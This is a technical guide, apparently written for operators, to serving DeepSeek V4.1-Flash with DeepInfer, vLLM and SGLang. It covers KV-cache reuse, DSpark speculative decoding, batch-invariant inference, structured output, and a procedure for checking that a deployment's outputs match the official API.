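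The best outside evidence comes from LMSYS, which tested the model on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, with replay off and on. The model answered correctly in 453 of 480 attempts with each setting.

This result makes a large loss unlikely, but chance alone could hide a difference of about three percentage points. AIME problems are also short, often a few hundred tokens, so the replay leaves out little text. The test gives almost no evidence about how well an agent works when it resumes a 100,000-token history with an approximate encoder window.

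A company that depends on long sessions should test this itself. It could replay recorded sessions twice, once with the window cache intact and once with it deleted before every turn, and compare how many tasks the agent completes each time.

In SGLang, both versions of bounded replay are off by default. With the decoder version on, SGLang can't report the probability the model assigns to each prompt token, which some evaluation methods need, because most prompt tokens never reach the last layer. In vLLM, the decoder version is on by default for AMD chips, but AMD builds from before 13 October fail at the first cache hit, according to vLLM's guide to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

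### What to use instead of DeepSeek's cache system

vLLM and SGLang already work with substitutes for the withheld cache code, which a DeepInfer user would have to adapt.

Chip memory may be enough for a small service. The vLLM guide estimates that V4.1-Flash leaves room for about 20 million cached tokens on four H200s. That is enough for about 140 agent histories of 142,000 tokens each, the median prompt length in AgentX.

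When chip memory is full, the engine can move caches to the server's main memory and then to disk. vLLM supports this for V4.1-Flash from version 0.31.0. In a small text-only test on four H200s, the developers loaded caches three times from main memory and three times from disk after a restart. The answers matched those the model gave without a stored cache.

SGLang's equivalent is HiCache, which Alibaba Cloud helped to develop. It uses chip memory, main memory and, optionally, 3FS. *SGLang HiCache* (Xie, 2025) quotes results from the hosting company Novita AI, which used HiCache with 3FS for a coding agent. Conversations often passed 25,000 tokens within about eight turns. The hit rate rose from 40% to 80%, so the share of prompt tokens the chips had to process fell from 60% to 20%. The average time to the first token fell by 56%, and throughput doubled.

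*Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026) reports an even larger gain for Red Hat's software. With long prompts on H100s, throughput rose 5.8-fold and the time to the first token fell from 60 seconds to 10. Gains of this size are likely only when the active sessions no longer fit in chip memory. Because V4.1-Flash has such a small cache, its operators will reach that point later than most.

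vLLM uses Mooncake Store when several replicas share a store. The operator can enlarge the store by adding disks or servers without AI chips.

Loading a stored cache should be much faster than recomputing it. A drive that reads 5 GB per second can load the global cache for 50,000 tokens in 9 milliseconds. Prefill for the same text takes roughly 800 trillion operations, or about 180 milliseconds on a B200 running at its full 8-bit speed. But AMD's *KV-Cache Offload* warns that loading can be slower than recomputing if an engine is set to transfer the cache directly between storage and chip in very small pieces.

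### Finding the cause of a low hit rate

The clearest symptom of a low hit rate is a time to first token that grows with the length of the whole conversation instead of the new message. In the 20-turn session, the last turn needs 32 times as much prefill without a cache as with one. If prefill and decode run on separate chips, a low hit rate can also look like a shortage of prefill machines.

An operator can judge an engine's reported hit rate by comparing it with the share of prompt tokens that could have been reused. The service's logs show how many tokens at the start of each prompt match the start of an earlier prompt. A hit rate of 40% is fine if only 45% of tokens match, but it points to a fault if 93% do.

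To test the external cache, AMD suggests sending the same long prompt twice and checking whether the engine reports any hits. If it reports none, two parts of the engine may be giving the same text different labels. In AMD's software, this usually happens because they run with different values of `PYTHONHASHSEED`, which affects how Python calculates the labels. The labels can also differ if the two parts split the text into pieces of different sizes.

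If the test succeeds but real traffic gets few cache hits, the prompts may differ near the top. Besides the time of day, common causes are user names and lists of tools that the application puts in a different order each time. Comparing two consecutive prompts from one session will show where they first differ.

A hit rate that is high at night and low at busy hours suggests that the store is too small. New sessions push out the caches of paused ones before their next turn. Adding memory or a disk tier should help.

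Requests may also go to a replica that doesn't have the cached work they need. If two replicas have separate caches and a router chooses between them at random, about half of all turns go to the replica that didn't handle the previous turn. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* describes this problem on Huawei chips and gives both replicas a shared Mooncake store. The vLLM guide instead uses routers that keep each session on the same part of the system, in one case for up to four hours.

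The Alauda setup is also limited to reusing prefixes of at least 16,384 tokens. In the example session, the second, third and fourth turns would therefore get no hits, which could puzzle an operator.

In models with sliding windows, a miss can also occur when the engine finds the stored text but no longer has the window for that position. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes an engine that ran DeepSeek-V4 with a hit rate of only 5.6%. The engine found matching global entries but rejected more than nine in ten matches for this reason. After the developers changed it to keep selected windows, the hit rate rose to 96.45% on the same traffic.

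Saving a window at every token would take too much memory, so vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt. If a second request shares only part of an earlier prompt, vLLM recomputes the window where the two diverge and saves it for later requests. Xiaomi has the same problem with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, in which 60 of 70 layers use a 128-token window. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* describes a prefix cache that accounts for these windows.

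Bounded replay in the encoder removes this cause of misses because the engine can rebuild the window at any position. But when SGLang added bounded replay in September, it didn't work with speculative decoding, so SGLang operators who want the faster decoding still have to make sure the engine keeps enough windows.

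## Generating several tokens per step with DSpark

Prefix caching saves work on the prompt, but the model still has to generate the answer, normally one token per step. DeepInfer can generate several tokens per step with DSpark, DeepSeek's version of speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next tokens, and the main model checks them.

### How the main model checks a draft

Each step has four parts:

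1. The draft model proposes *k* tokens.
2. The main model processes the last confirmed token and the *k* drafts together, as it would in prefill. For each position, this gives the probability of every possible next token.
3. The engine goes through the drafts from left to right and accepts or rejects each one. At the first rejection it discards all the later drafts, because they continue a text that no longer exists.
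4. The main model supplies one token of its own. It replaces the rejected draft or, if the engine accepted all the drafts, follows the last one.

A step therefore yields at least one token and at most *k* + 1.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias made Google's T5-XXL model two to three times faster this way in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues sped up DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). Neither group had to change the main model, and both used an acceptance rule that leaves its output distribution unchanged.

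For each drafted token *x*, the rule compares the main model's probability, *p*(*x*), with the draft model's, *q*(*x*). The engine accepts *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). If it rejects *x*, it draws a replacement only from tokens that the main model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, each with probability proportional to the difference.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The main model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while the draft model gives each 0.5. When the draft model proposes A, the engine always accepts it, which contributes 0.5 to A's total. When the draft model proposes B, the engine accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to B's total. In the remaining 0.2 of cases, the engine rejects B and chooses A, because A is the only token with a higher probability under the main model than under the draft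 model. A's total is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B's is 0.3, the same as the main model's probabilities.

A poor draft model therefore slows the answer down without making it worse. The guarantee covers probabilities, so two runs can still produce different texts. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only within the chip's numerical precision.

In the example, the engine accepts 80% of drafts. If every draft has the same chance *a* of acceptance once the drafts before it have passed, the expected number of tokens per step is

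1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

The first term, 1, is the main model's own token, and each later term is the probability that one more draft token is accepted. With *a* = 0.8, three draft tokens give 2.95 tokens per step on average, and five give 3.69. The fourth and fifth together add only 0.74 tokens, and the average would stay below 5 however many tokens were drafted.

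### Why checking is cheap on a quiet chip and costly on a busy one

The table below shows tokens per second for the whole chip, again using the 7-billion-parameter model on one A100. It assumes 500 tokens of context per request, an acceptance probability of 0.8, and that each step takes as long as the slower of reading the memory and doing the arithmetic. It leaves out the draft model's time.

| Requests in the batch | No drafts | 1 draft | 3 drafts | 5 drafts |
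|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 262 | 429 | 536 |
| 32 | 4,370 | 7,870 | 12,900 | 13,700 |
| 128 | 14,800 | 20,100 | 16,400 | 13,700 |

With one request, the chip takes 6.9 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.27 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for six tokens. Checking five drafts adds no time to the step, so the user's answer arrives 3.7 times as fast. With 128 requests, five drafts per request bring each step to 768 tokens, and the arithmetic takes 34 milliseconds instead of the 6 it would take without drafts. The chip produces output more slowly than it would without them, because it spends much of its time on tokens that the engine throws away.

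Real engines behave the same way. In tests on vLLM, *AgentSpec* (2026) found that a widely used draft model, EAGLE-3, made generation more than 2.5 times as fast with one request at a time. Once the maximum batch size exceeded 32, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends speculative decoding for small batches and never for large ones. That advice is too strict if the engine can vary the number of drafts, since one draft still helps in the bottom row of the table.

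Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception on a lightly loaded chip, because processing more tokens at once means reading more experts. One token needs only six of V4.1-Flash's 384 experts in each layer, but six tokens would need about 35 if their experts were chosen at random. Neighboring tokens probably share some experts, but drafts still add more work here than the table shows. The extra reading disappears in large batches, which use nearly all the experts anyway.

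### How DSpark drafts five tokens

Older draft models such as EAGLE-3 guess one token at a time. Each guess can build on the previous one, but drafting time grows with the number of guesses, so the draft model has to be very small. Parallel draft models such as DFlash make all their guesses in a single pass and can have more layers, but they choose each token without knowing the others. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem", which a parallel draft model may combine into "of problem".

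DSpark does most of the work in parallel and then adds a small sequential part. In V4.1-Flash, the parallel part has three layers that look back over 128 tokens. One pass through them gives a score *U* to every possible token at each of five positions. The sequential part, called the Markov head, then goes through the positions in order and adjusts the scores according to the token just chosen:

probability of token *v* at position *k* ∝ exp(*U*ₖ(*v*) + *B*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *v*))

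Here *B* measures how well *v* follows the previous token, *x*ₖ₋₁. After "of", it makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. A full table of *B* for 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion entries. DSpark approximates it as the product of two thin matrices, which each have 256 numbers per token and together have about 51 million.

Cheng and colleagues trained all three kinds of draft model on the same data and measured how often the main model, Qwen3-4B, accepted the token at each position after accepting all the earlier ones. In chat, DFlash's acceptance rate fell from 72% at the first position to 63% at the last, while EAGLE-3's rose from 53% to 74%. The first position matters most, because a rejection there wastes the whole draft. DSpark's rate started high and declined little. With seven draft tokens per step, DSpark averaged 5.57 tokens per step in mathematics, 5.12 in code and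 3.49 in chat, counting the main model's own token. Across the three subjects, that was 31% more than EAGLE-3 and 16% more than DFlash. The Markov head added at most 1.3% to the time per step.

### Choosing which drafts to check

DSpark always drafts five tokens in DeepSeek's service, but the main model doesn't have to check all of them. Another small part of the draft model, the confidence head, estimates the chance that each token will be accepted if all the earlier ones are. Multiplying a token's estimate by those of all the tokens before it gives its overall estimated chance of being accepted. The table shows two requests, one with an estimate of 0.95 for every token and the other with 0.6.

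| Request | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Poem | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The scheduler ranks the drafts of all requests together and looks for the cutoff that gives the most tokens per second. It needs a table, measured when the engine starts, of how many steps per second the chips run at each batch size. In effect, a draft is worth checking if its chance of being accepted exceeds the number of tokens the engine would otherwise produce in the extra time the check takes.

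If a busy engine produces 20,000 tokens per second and one more draft lengthens the step by 0.02 milliseconds, the cutoff is 0.4. The engine then checks all five code drafts but only the first draft for the poem. For these two requests, this reduces the tokens the main model processes from 12 to 8 and the expected output from 7.7 tokens to 6.9. On a quiet engine, an extra draft adds almost no time, so the cutoff is near zero and the engine checks every draft.

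The estimates have to be accurate as well as correctly ranked, because the scheduler uses them to calculate throughput. The raw estimates were too confident, with an average error of 3% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues reduced the error to about 1% by rescaling the estimates, one position at a time, to match acceptance rates on separate test data.

Choosing drafts carelessly could also change the model's answers. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a scheduler that chose based on the drafted token might send A for checking and skip B. Whenever it skipped B, the main model would pick a token afresh and choose A 70% of the time. A would then appear with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 instead of 0.7. DSpark avoids this by setting the total number of drafts to check from estimates made two steps earlier, before the current drafts existed. Using these earlier estimates also suits a scheduler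 that plans ahead of the GPU. The current estimates decide only which drafts to include in that total, and a request's later drafts can never be chosen ahead of its earlier ones.

LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) reports how many tokens the scheduler allowed per request in each check on mixed traffic, with a maximum of six. The average was 5.24 for school mathematics problems, 3.78 for difficult chat questions and 2.91 for poetry. Compared with checking everything, trimming made no difference with one request at a time and helped more as the load increased.

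### What the 85% and the 6% measure

When DeepSeek released DSpark in June 2026, Jiang (2026) reported in *Faster AI, lower costs* that it sped up inference by up to 85%. The figure comes from live traffic on a preview version of V4-Flash. DeepSeek compared DSpark with its previous system, MTP-1, which already used speculative decoding but drafted only one token. At the same total cluster throughput, each user received tokens 60% to 85% faster with V4-Flash and 57% to 78% faster with V4-Pro.

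The formula makes a gain of this size plausible. With an acceptance probability of 0.75, drafting one token gives 1.75 tokens per step and drafting five gives 3.29, which is 88% more before counting the extra work.

DeepSeek reports much smaller gains for DeepInfer and V4.1-Flash. According to Riley, choosing which drafts to check cuts the number checked per step by about 30%, and DeepSeek estimated that this raises throughput by 4% to 7% at its production load. 卜淑情 reports a measured gain of 6% over always checking five drafts.

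| Gain | What improved | New system | Old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–85% | Speed for each user at equal total throughput | DSpark on V4-Flash | One draft |
| 51% | Total throughput at 80 tokens per second for each user | DSpark on V4-Flash | One draft |
| 6% | Total throughput | DSpark on V4.1-Flash, variable checking | DSpark on V4.1-Flash, always checking five |

The 85% and the 6% have different baselines. The 85% is the gain from replacing a single draft with a better draft model and up to five drafts. In the second comparison, both systems already have that draft model and up to five drafts, so the 6% is the gain from variable checking alone. Adding the two figures would be wrong, as would expecting DeepInfer to be 85% faster than another engine that also uses DSpark.

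Checking 30% fewer drafts raises throughput by only 6%. Always checking five drafts means processing six tokens per request at each step, counting the last confirmed one. With 30% fewer drafts, the average falls to 4.5, a reduction of a quarter. The step shortens by less than that because the chips still have to read the weights and caches and run the draft model. Each step also yields slightly fewer tokens, since a few of the skipped drafts would have passed. If the step became 8.5% shorter and yielded 3% fewer tokens, throughput would rise by 6%. For a decode group of 64 chips, that is equivalent to adding almost four chips.

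Variable checking may matter more at higher loads. Cheng and colleagues say DeepSeek stayed with one draft token for so long because always checking three or five reduced total throughput when many users were online. They also report that DSpark raised throughput by 661% when each user had to receive 120 tokens per second. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary savings, because the old system could barely reach this speed and served very few users at it.

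Results from outside tests also depend heavily on the setup. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark*, Price measured a gain of only 15% to 25% over the model's built-in drafting, with one request at a time on two to four workstation cards. The extra expert weights that each draft requires may explain part of the difference. LMSYS, also running one request at a time, measured an increase from 606 to 1,120 tokens per second with another model, Ling-3.0-flash. DSpark produced almost ten tokens per step in that test, compared with about three for the older method.

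### Tuning the number of drafts

An operator first needs to know how many answers are in progress at once. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimate this with Little's law, which multiplies the arrival rate by the time each request takes. If 20 requests arrive per second and each takes 10 seconds, about 200 are in progress. At steady traffic, faster decoding reduces this number, which makes batches smaller and drafts quicker to check.

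An operator should compare no drafts, a short fixed draft, five fixed drafts and variable checking, using the company's own prompts at both quiet and busy hours, and record total throughput and the time between tokens for each setting. A public benchmark can't replace this test because draft acceptance depends too much on the text.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many tokens each step produces. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B DSpark* lists a draft model that has an acceptance rate of about 30% but yields more than five tokens per step because it proposes 15 at a time. In chat, Cheng and colleagues used trimming to raise the acceptance rate from 46% to 96%. They checked only the drafts most likely to be accepted, so each step produced fewer tokens.

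Trimming also hides what the main model would have accepted, so the operator can't tell whether the scheduler trims too much. SGLang has a test mode for this, which checks the full draft but uses only the tokens the scheduler would have allowed. In LMSYS's mixed traffic, the trimmed checks kept 88% to 97% of the tokens full checks would have yielded.

If variable checking doesn't help at busy hours, the table of step times may be wrong. The operator should measure it again after changing the chips, the kernels or the spread of experts. Step times also depend on context length, and vLLM (2026) measures its table with 8,192 tokens of context by default, which may be far too short for agents. Step time also rises in jumps. For example, vLLM runs a batch of 121 tokens with a CUDA graph built for 128, so checking seven more draft tokens would add almost no time.

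DSpark's draft model writes all five tokens before the scheduler discards any, so trimming does not reduce the drafting computation. On traffic where the main model usually rejects the first draft token, generation may be faster with speculative decoding turned off.

### Signs of a badly matched draft model

The acceptance rule prevents a badly matched draft model from changing the answers, so a bad match only slows generation. If the acceptance probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, five draft tokens yield 1.66 tokens per step instead of 3.69, and the engine generates less than half as fast at light load.

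Difficult text can also lower acceptance, so the operator should compare tasks. Low acceptance in poetry but not in code is normal. If acceptance is low everywhere, including at the first position, the draft model probably doesn't match the main one. A company with a fine-tuned model can run the same prompts through DeepSeek's original weights. If the original accepts many more drafts, fine-tuning has changed the main model so that the draft model no longer predicts its output as well.

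DeepSeek avoided this problem by updating DSpark throughout post-training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company had first trained DSpark with the main model fixed, and DSpark's training never affected the main model.

A programming mistake can be harder to find. *TreeSpark* (2026) warns that an engine may read the draft model's output one position off and still seem to work. The engine still accepts some drafts because the Markov head can often guess a plausible next token from the previous token alone. An operator who sees a low acceptance rate with unmodified weights should suspect the software and compare the acceptance rate at each position with another engine's on the same prompts.

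The confidence head can be wrong even when the drafts are good. If it predicts that 80% of a group of drafts will survive and only 50% do, the scheduler will check too many during busy hours. Rescaling the estimates using recent traffic may fix this without retraining the draft model.

For retraining, DeepSeek published DeepSpec, a code repository that can train DSpark, DFlash and EAGLE-3 draft models. In its published tests, DeepSeek had each main model answer 1.3 million prompts, so that the draft model learned to imitate its main model. Training the draft model's guesses gives most weight to reducing the difference between the two models' probabilities. This directly raises acceptance, which equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. For tokens A and B, whose probabilities each differ by 0.2, acceptance is 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8.

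According to a copy of DeepSpec's instructions on CodeKK, the default scripts are set up for one machine with eight GPUs. The examples use much smaller main models, such as Qwen3-4B, and DeepSeek trained the draft models for V4 in an internal framework. A company that has fine-tuned V4.1-Flash will therefore probably need to adapt the scripts and use more hardware.

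## Checking that the deployment gives the right outputs

A badly matched draft model only slows DeepInfer down, but other faults make its answers worse, often without an error message. A company may then blame the model for a mistake in its own software.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

One cause is the number format. A host can save memory by converting the weights or the KV cache to a format with fewer bits. If a format could store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 would become 0.4. Together, many such rounding errors may be unnoticeable in a short answer but still spoil a long one, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

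Wrong settings can do as much damage. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, reports that wrong settings of this kind explained a significant share of the complaints it investigated about low benchmark scores.

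Mistakes can also happen when software converts messages into tokens and back. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2 with about 4,000 requests, many of which should have led the model to call a tool, such as a web search. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218, for three main reasons:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
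- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the prompt template, which arranges the messages for the model, pasted the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- The parser, which finds tool calls in the model's output, expected each call's label to have a certain form. When the model wrote a slightly different label, the parser threw away the whole call.

After the fixes, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls. More than 300 others still failed, and in some of these the model had called a tool that wasn't in the request.

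### How the order of additions changes an answer

Even with the right format, settings and prompt, two runs can differ because of rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,230, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total of 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
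- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the order of additions varies mainly because the batch size changes. When a batch has many requests, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a chip's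 cores finish at unpredictable times, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on SGLang changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is worse in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

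### Batch invariance and deterministic sampling

Batch invariance means that a request gets the same output whatever other requests the engine processes with it. This requires every kernel to add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. The guarantee covers only one combination of weights, software, chips and layout. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that answers can also change with the type of chip or the number of chips that share each calculation.

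Above temperature 0, the engine also draws random numbers to choose tokens. Deterministic sampling makes these draws repeatable, usually by seeding the random number generator with a value the user supplies. Without batch invariance, the same seed may still produce different text because the probabilities can shift slightly from batch to batch. Neither feature ensures correct answers, since a faulty deployment can give the same wrong answer every time.

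DeepInfer has both features (Lane, *The Decoder Only Pours Part Of The Bedrock*, 2026), but at release they worked only on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's production code for Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026) may have changed this, so owners of Huawei chips should check the current documentation.

Batch invariance makes inference slower because the engine can't use some of its fastest kernels. The table compares each system with an engine on its standard settings.

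| System | Measured by | Time compared with standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| First version for vLLM, 2025 | Thinking Machines | 2.1 times the total time |
| The same with a better attention kernel | Thinking Machines | 1.6 times the total time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | LMSYS | 1.3 times on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.6 to 6.3 times per output token |
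| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 2.8 to 10.3 times per output token |
| Detent, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times per output token |

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a much smaller slowdown from deterministic inference in SGLang than Xin and colleagues do, probably partly because the later tests split larger models over four H100s and varied the load. Xin and colleagues were also comparing SGLang with their own system.

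Detent is faster because many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Outputs can change when the engine switches between kernels according to the batch size, so Detent chooses kernels in advance to suit the expected traffic. Two other projects also reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels and then verifies them, much as in speculative decoding. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary. It pads batches with dummy work so that their shape, and therefore the order of additions, stays the same.

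DeepSeek designed its own kernels for this purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two for attention during decode. One processes each request's text on a single core. The other spreads each request over several cores when the last few requests would otherwise leave many idle, but it adds the numbers in exactly the same order. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's standard matrix library with DeepGEMM and mostly stopped splitting sums between cores. DeepSeek says the overhead for attention is negligible and its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases. If that also holds for V4.1-Flash in DeepInfer, batch invariance should add far less overhead than in the 2025 systems. An operator can measure the overhead by running the same traffic with the feature on and off.

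Most chat services don't need identical answers. They are most useful to engineers looking for a fault and to researchers who train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. The training software recalculates the probability of every token that the engine produced. Xin and colleagues found that only 1% to 48% of these probabilities matched the engine's exactly when it used its standard settings. In one experiment, this mismatch made training collapse, while a run with exact matches stayed stable.

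### Forcing answers into a fixed format

A program that reads the model's answers needs them in a predictable format. With structured output, the user specifies this format with either a JSON schema, which lists the answer's fields and what each may contain, or a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. 卜淑情 reports that DeepInfer supports both.

At every step, the engine works out which tokens could continue the answer without breaking the rules, and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose a schema has a field called "urgent" that must be true or false. When the model reaches this field, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "true" 0.3, "false" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. The engine removes all but "true" and "false" and scales their probabilities up to 0.75 and 0.25.

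With a regular expression, the engine tracks its position in the pattern. For example, if an order number consists of two capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, then after "AB-12" the engine permits tokens with one or two digits, such as "3" or "34", but not "345", which would make five digits. JSON fields can contain other fields, so the engine also has to track which brackets are still open. With speculative decoding, it needs a separate list of permitted tokens for each draft.

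The same method can restrict the model to the tools provided in a request. Moonshot's service does this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time of the Kimi test.

Structured output guarantees the form of a finished answer, but the content may still be wrong. If a customer's email contains no order number and the schema requires one, the model has to make one up, so a schema should allow an empty value wherever information may be missing. The answer can also be invalid if it reaches the length limit before the closing bracket.

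### What deepseek-recipe does

DeepSeek published deepseek-recipe, its converter between messages and tokens, under the MIT license. According to 卜淑情, it handles three common formats: OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses, and Anthropic's Messages. An application written for either company's service can therefore switch to V4.1-Flash with few changes.

DeepSeek's models use special tokens to mark where a user's turn begins, where the model's reasoning starts and ends, and where it calls a tool. If every host writes its own converter, each may make different mistakes with these tokens, like those in the Kimi test. A host that uses deepseek-recipe should avoid such mistakes if the converter works like DeepSeek's official API, as DeepSeek says it does.

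Converting the output is difficult because the answer arrives a few tokens at a time. A tool call may span dozens of tokens, and the converter has to recognize it from the start. Otherwise the user sees a fragment of code in the answer, and the application never runs the tool. A similar mistake could show the user the model's private reasoning as part of its answer.

deepseek-recipe also speeds up long prompts. It finds the special tokens first and then converts the stretches of ordinary text between them in parallel. It can't correct a wrong temperature, a damaged KV cache or a faulty kernel, because these affect the model's calculations after the conversion.

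### How much hosts differ

After one benchmark gave very different results for the official Kimi service and another host, Moonshot AI tested a range of hosts and found that such differences were widespread. Its results also show that checking whether output is valid is not enough. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports a November 2025 test in which Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on the official service, 1,984 on that service's faster version and 1,703 on the hosting company Fireworks. All the calls were valid, but the model made 13% fewer on Fireworks than on the official service. An agent that fails to look something up may give a worse answer without any visible error.

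*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Of 29 hosts in the sample, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1. Prices were often close to the developer's own, but speed, maximum prompt length, supported formats and error messages varied more. These differences can break an application even if the model runs perfectly. A host with a lower length limit may not accept an agent's long history, and an application can't react properly to an error if the host sends an empty message or the wrong error code.

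Both groups have a commercial interest in the subject. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they didn't test the quality of the answers. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, but the vLLM case supports its main point, since the faults were in public code and fixing them more than quadrupled the number of valid calls.

### A checking procedure

DeepSeek's own API is the natural reference for checking the outputs of a V4.1-Flash deployment. The steps below start with the checks that need the fewest resources. A company should fix each failure before moving on, because a wrong prompt or setting will distort all the later results.

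1. Compare the model version, temperature and length limits with those of DeepSeek's API. It is a failure if any of them differs, or if the server accepts a setting and then ignores it. Moonshot AI also requires hosts to pass this kind of check before any benchmark.

2. Convert about 100 conversations with deepseek-recipe and compare the result with the token numbers that reach the engine. Include tool calls, empty messages and long histories. A single different token is a failure. One message should contain the characters of a special marker as ordinary text. If the server treats them as a real marker, a user could fake part of the conversation.

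3. On Nvidia chips, turn on batch invariance and send one prompt 100 times at temperature 0, sometimes alone and sometimes with 31 others. Any difference between the answers is a failure. Clear stored caches between runs, because SWA Bounded Replay is approximate and could cause differences by itself. Then repeat the test at temperature 1 with a fixed seed and DSpark on. DSpark checks fewer drafts when the engine is busy, which could change how the engine uses its random numbers.

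4. Take 500 texts, cut each off at a random point, and ask both DeepInfer and another engine with the original weights for the next token and its probability. Exact agreement isn't realistic here. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, an exact comparison works only when both sides use the same software and chips. To find the normal amount of disagreement, run the other engine twice with different batch sizes. It is a failure if DeepInfer disagrees with it clearly more often than it disagrees with itself. The likely causes are a wrong number format or a faulty kernel.

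5. Send a few thousand prompts with tools to both the deployment and DeepSeek's API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* does this for Kimi K2 by replaying Moonshot's test prompts and comparing when the model calls a tool and what each call contains. If about a third of 4,000 requests lead to a tool call, chance can explain a difference of up to about 80 calls. A larger gap is a failure, as is a clearly higher share of invalid calls.

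6. Request several hundred answers in the formats the company will use, and check each against its schema. A finished answer that breaks the schema is a failure. Count answers that reached the length limit separately, since raising the limit may be enough to fix them.

7. Compare scores on long tasks, first with little traffic and then at full load with stored caches in use. Moonshot AI uses a mathematics competition with very long answers for this purpose, because it reveals cache faults and rounding damage that short tests miss. A score below the official API's by more than chance would explain is a failure.

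The last step needs many tasks. If the official service succeeds at 80% of 500 tasks, a gap of up to five percentage points may be due to chance. To detect a gap of two points, a company would need about 3,000 tasks. Moonshot AI's full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 chips each. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $480, little compared with the rent for 128 chips.

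Engineers should repeat the first six steps whenever they change the weights, the chips, the engine or one of its kernel libraries. They can save the long tasks for larger changes, such as a new model version or a different number format. A company that buys access from a host usually can't see the token numbers or control the batches, so it has to rely on tests of the settings, tool calls, formats and long tasks. It should repeat those tests from time to time, since a host can change its software without telling customers.

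## Choosing between DeepInfer, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

A company that can check an engine's outputs can try several engines and keep the cheapest that passes. For V4.1-Flash, the realistic alternatives to DeepInfer are vLLM and SGLang. The other well-known engine is Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, but Nvidia has used vLLM and SGLang to run V4.1-Flash in hardware tests.

### The rival engines

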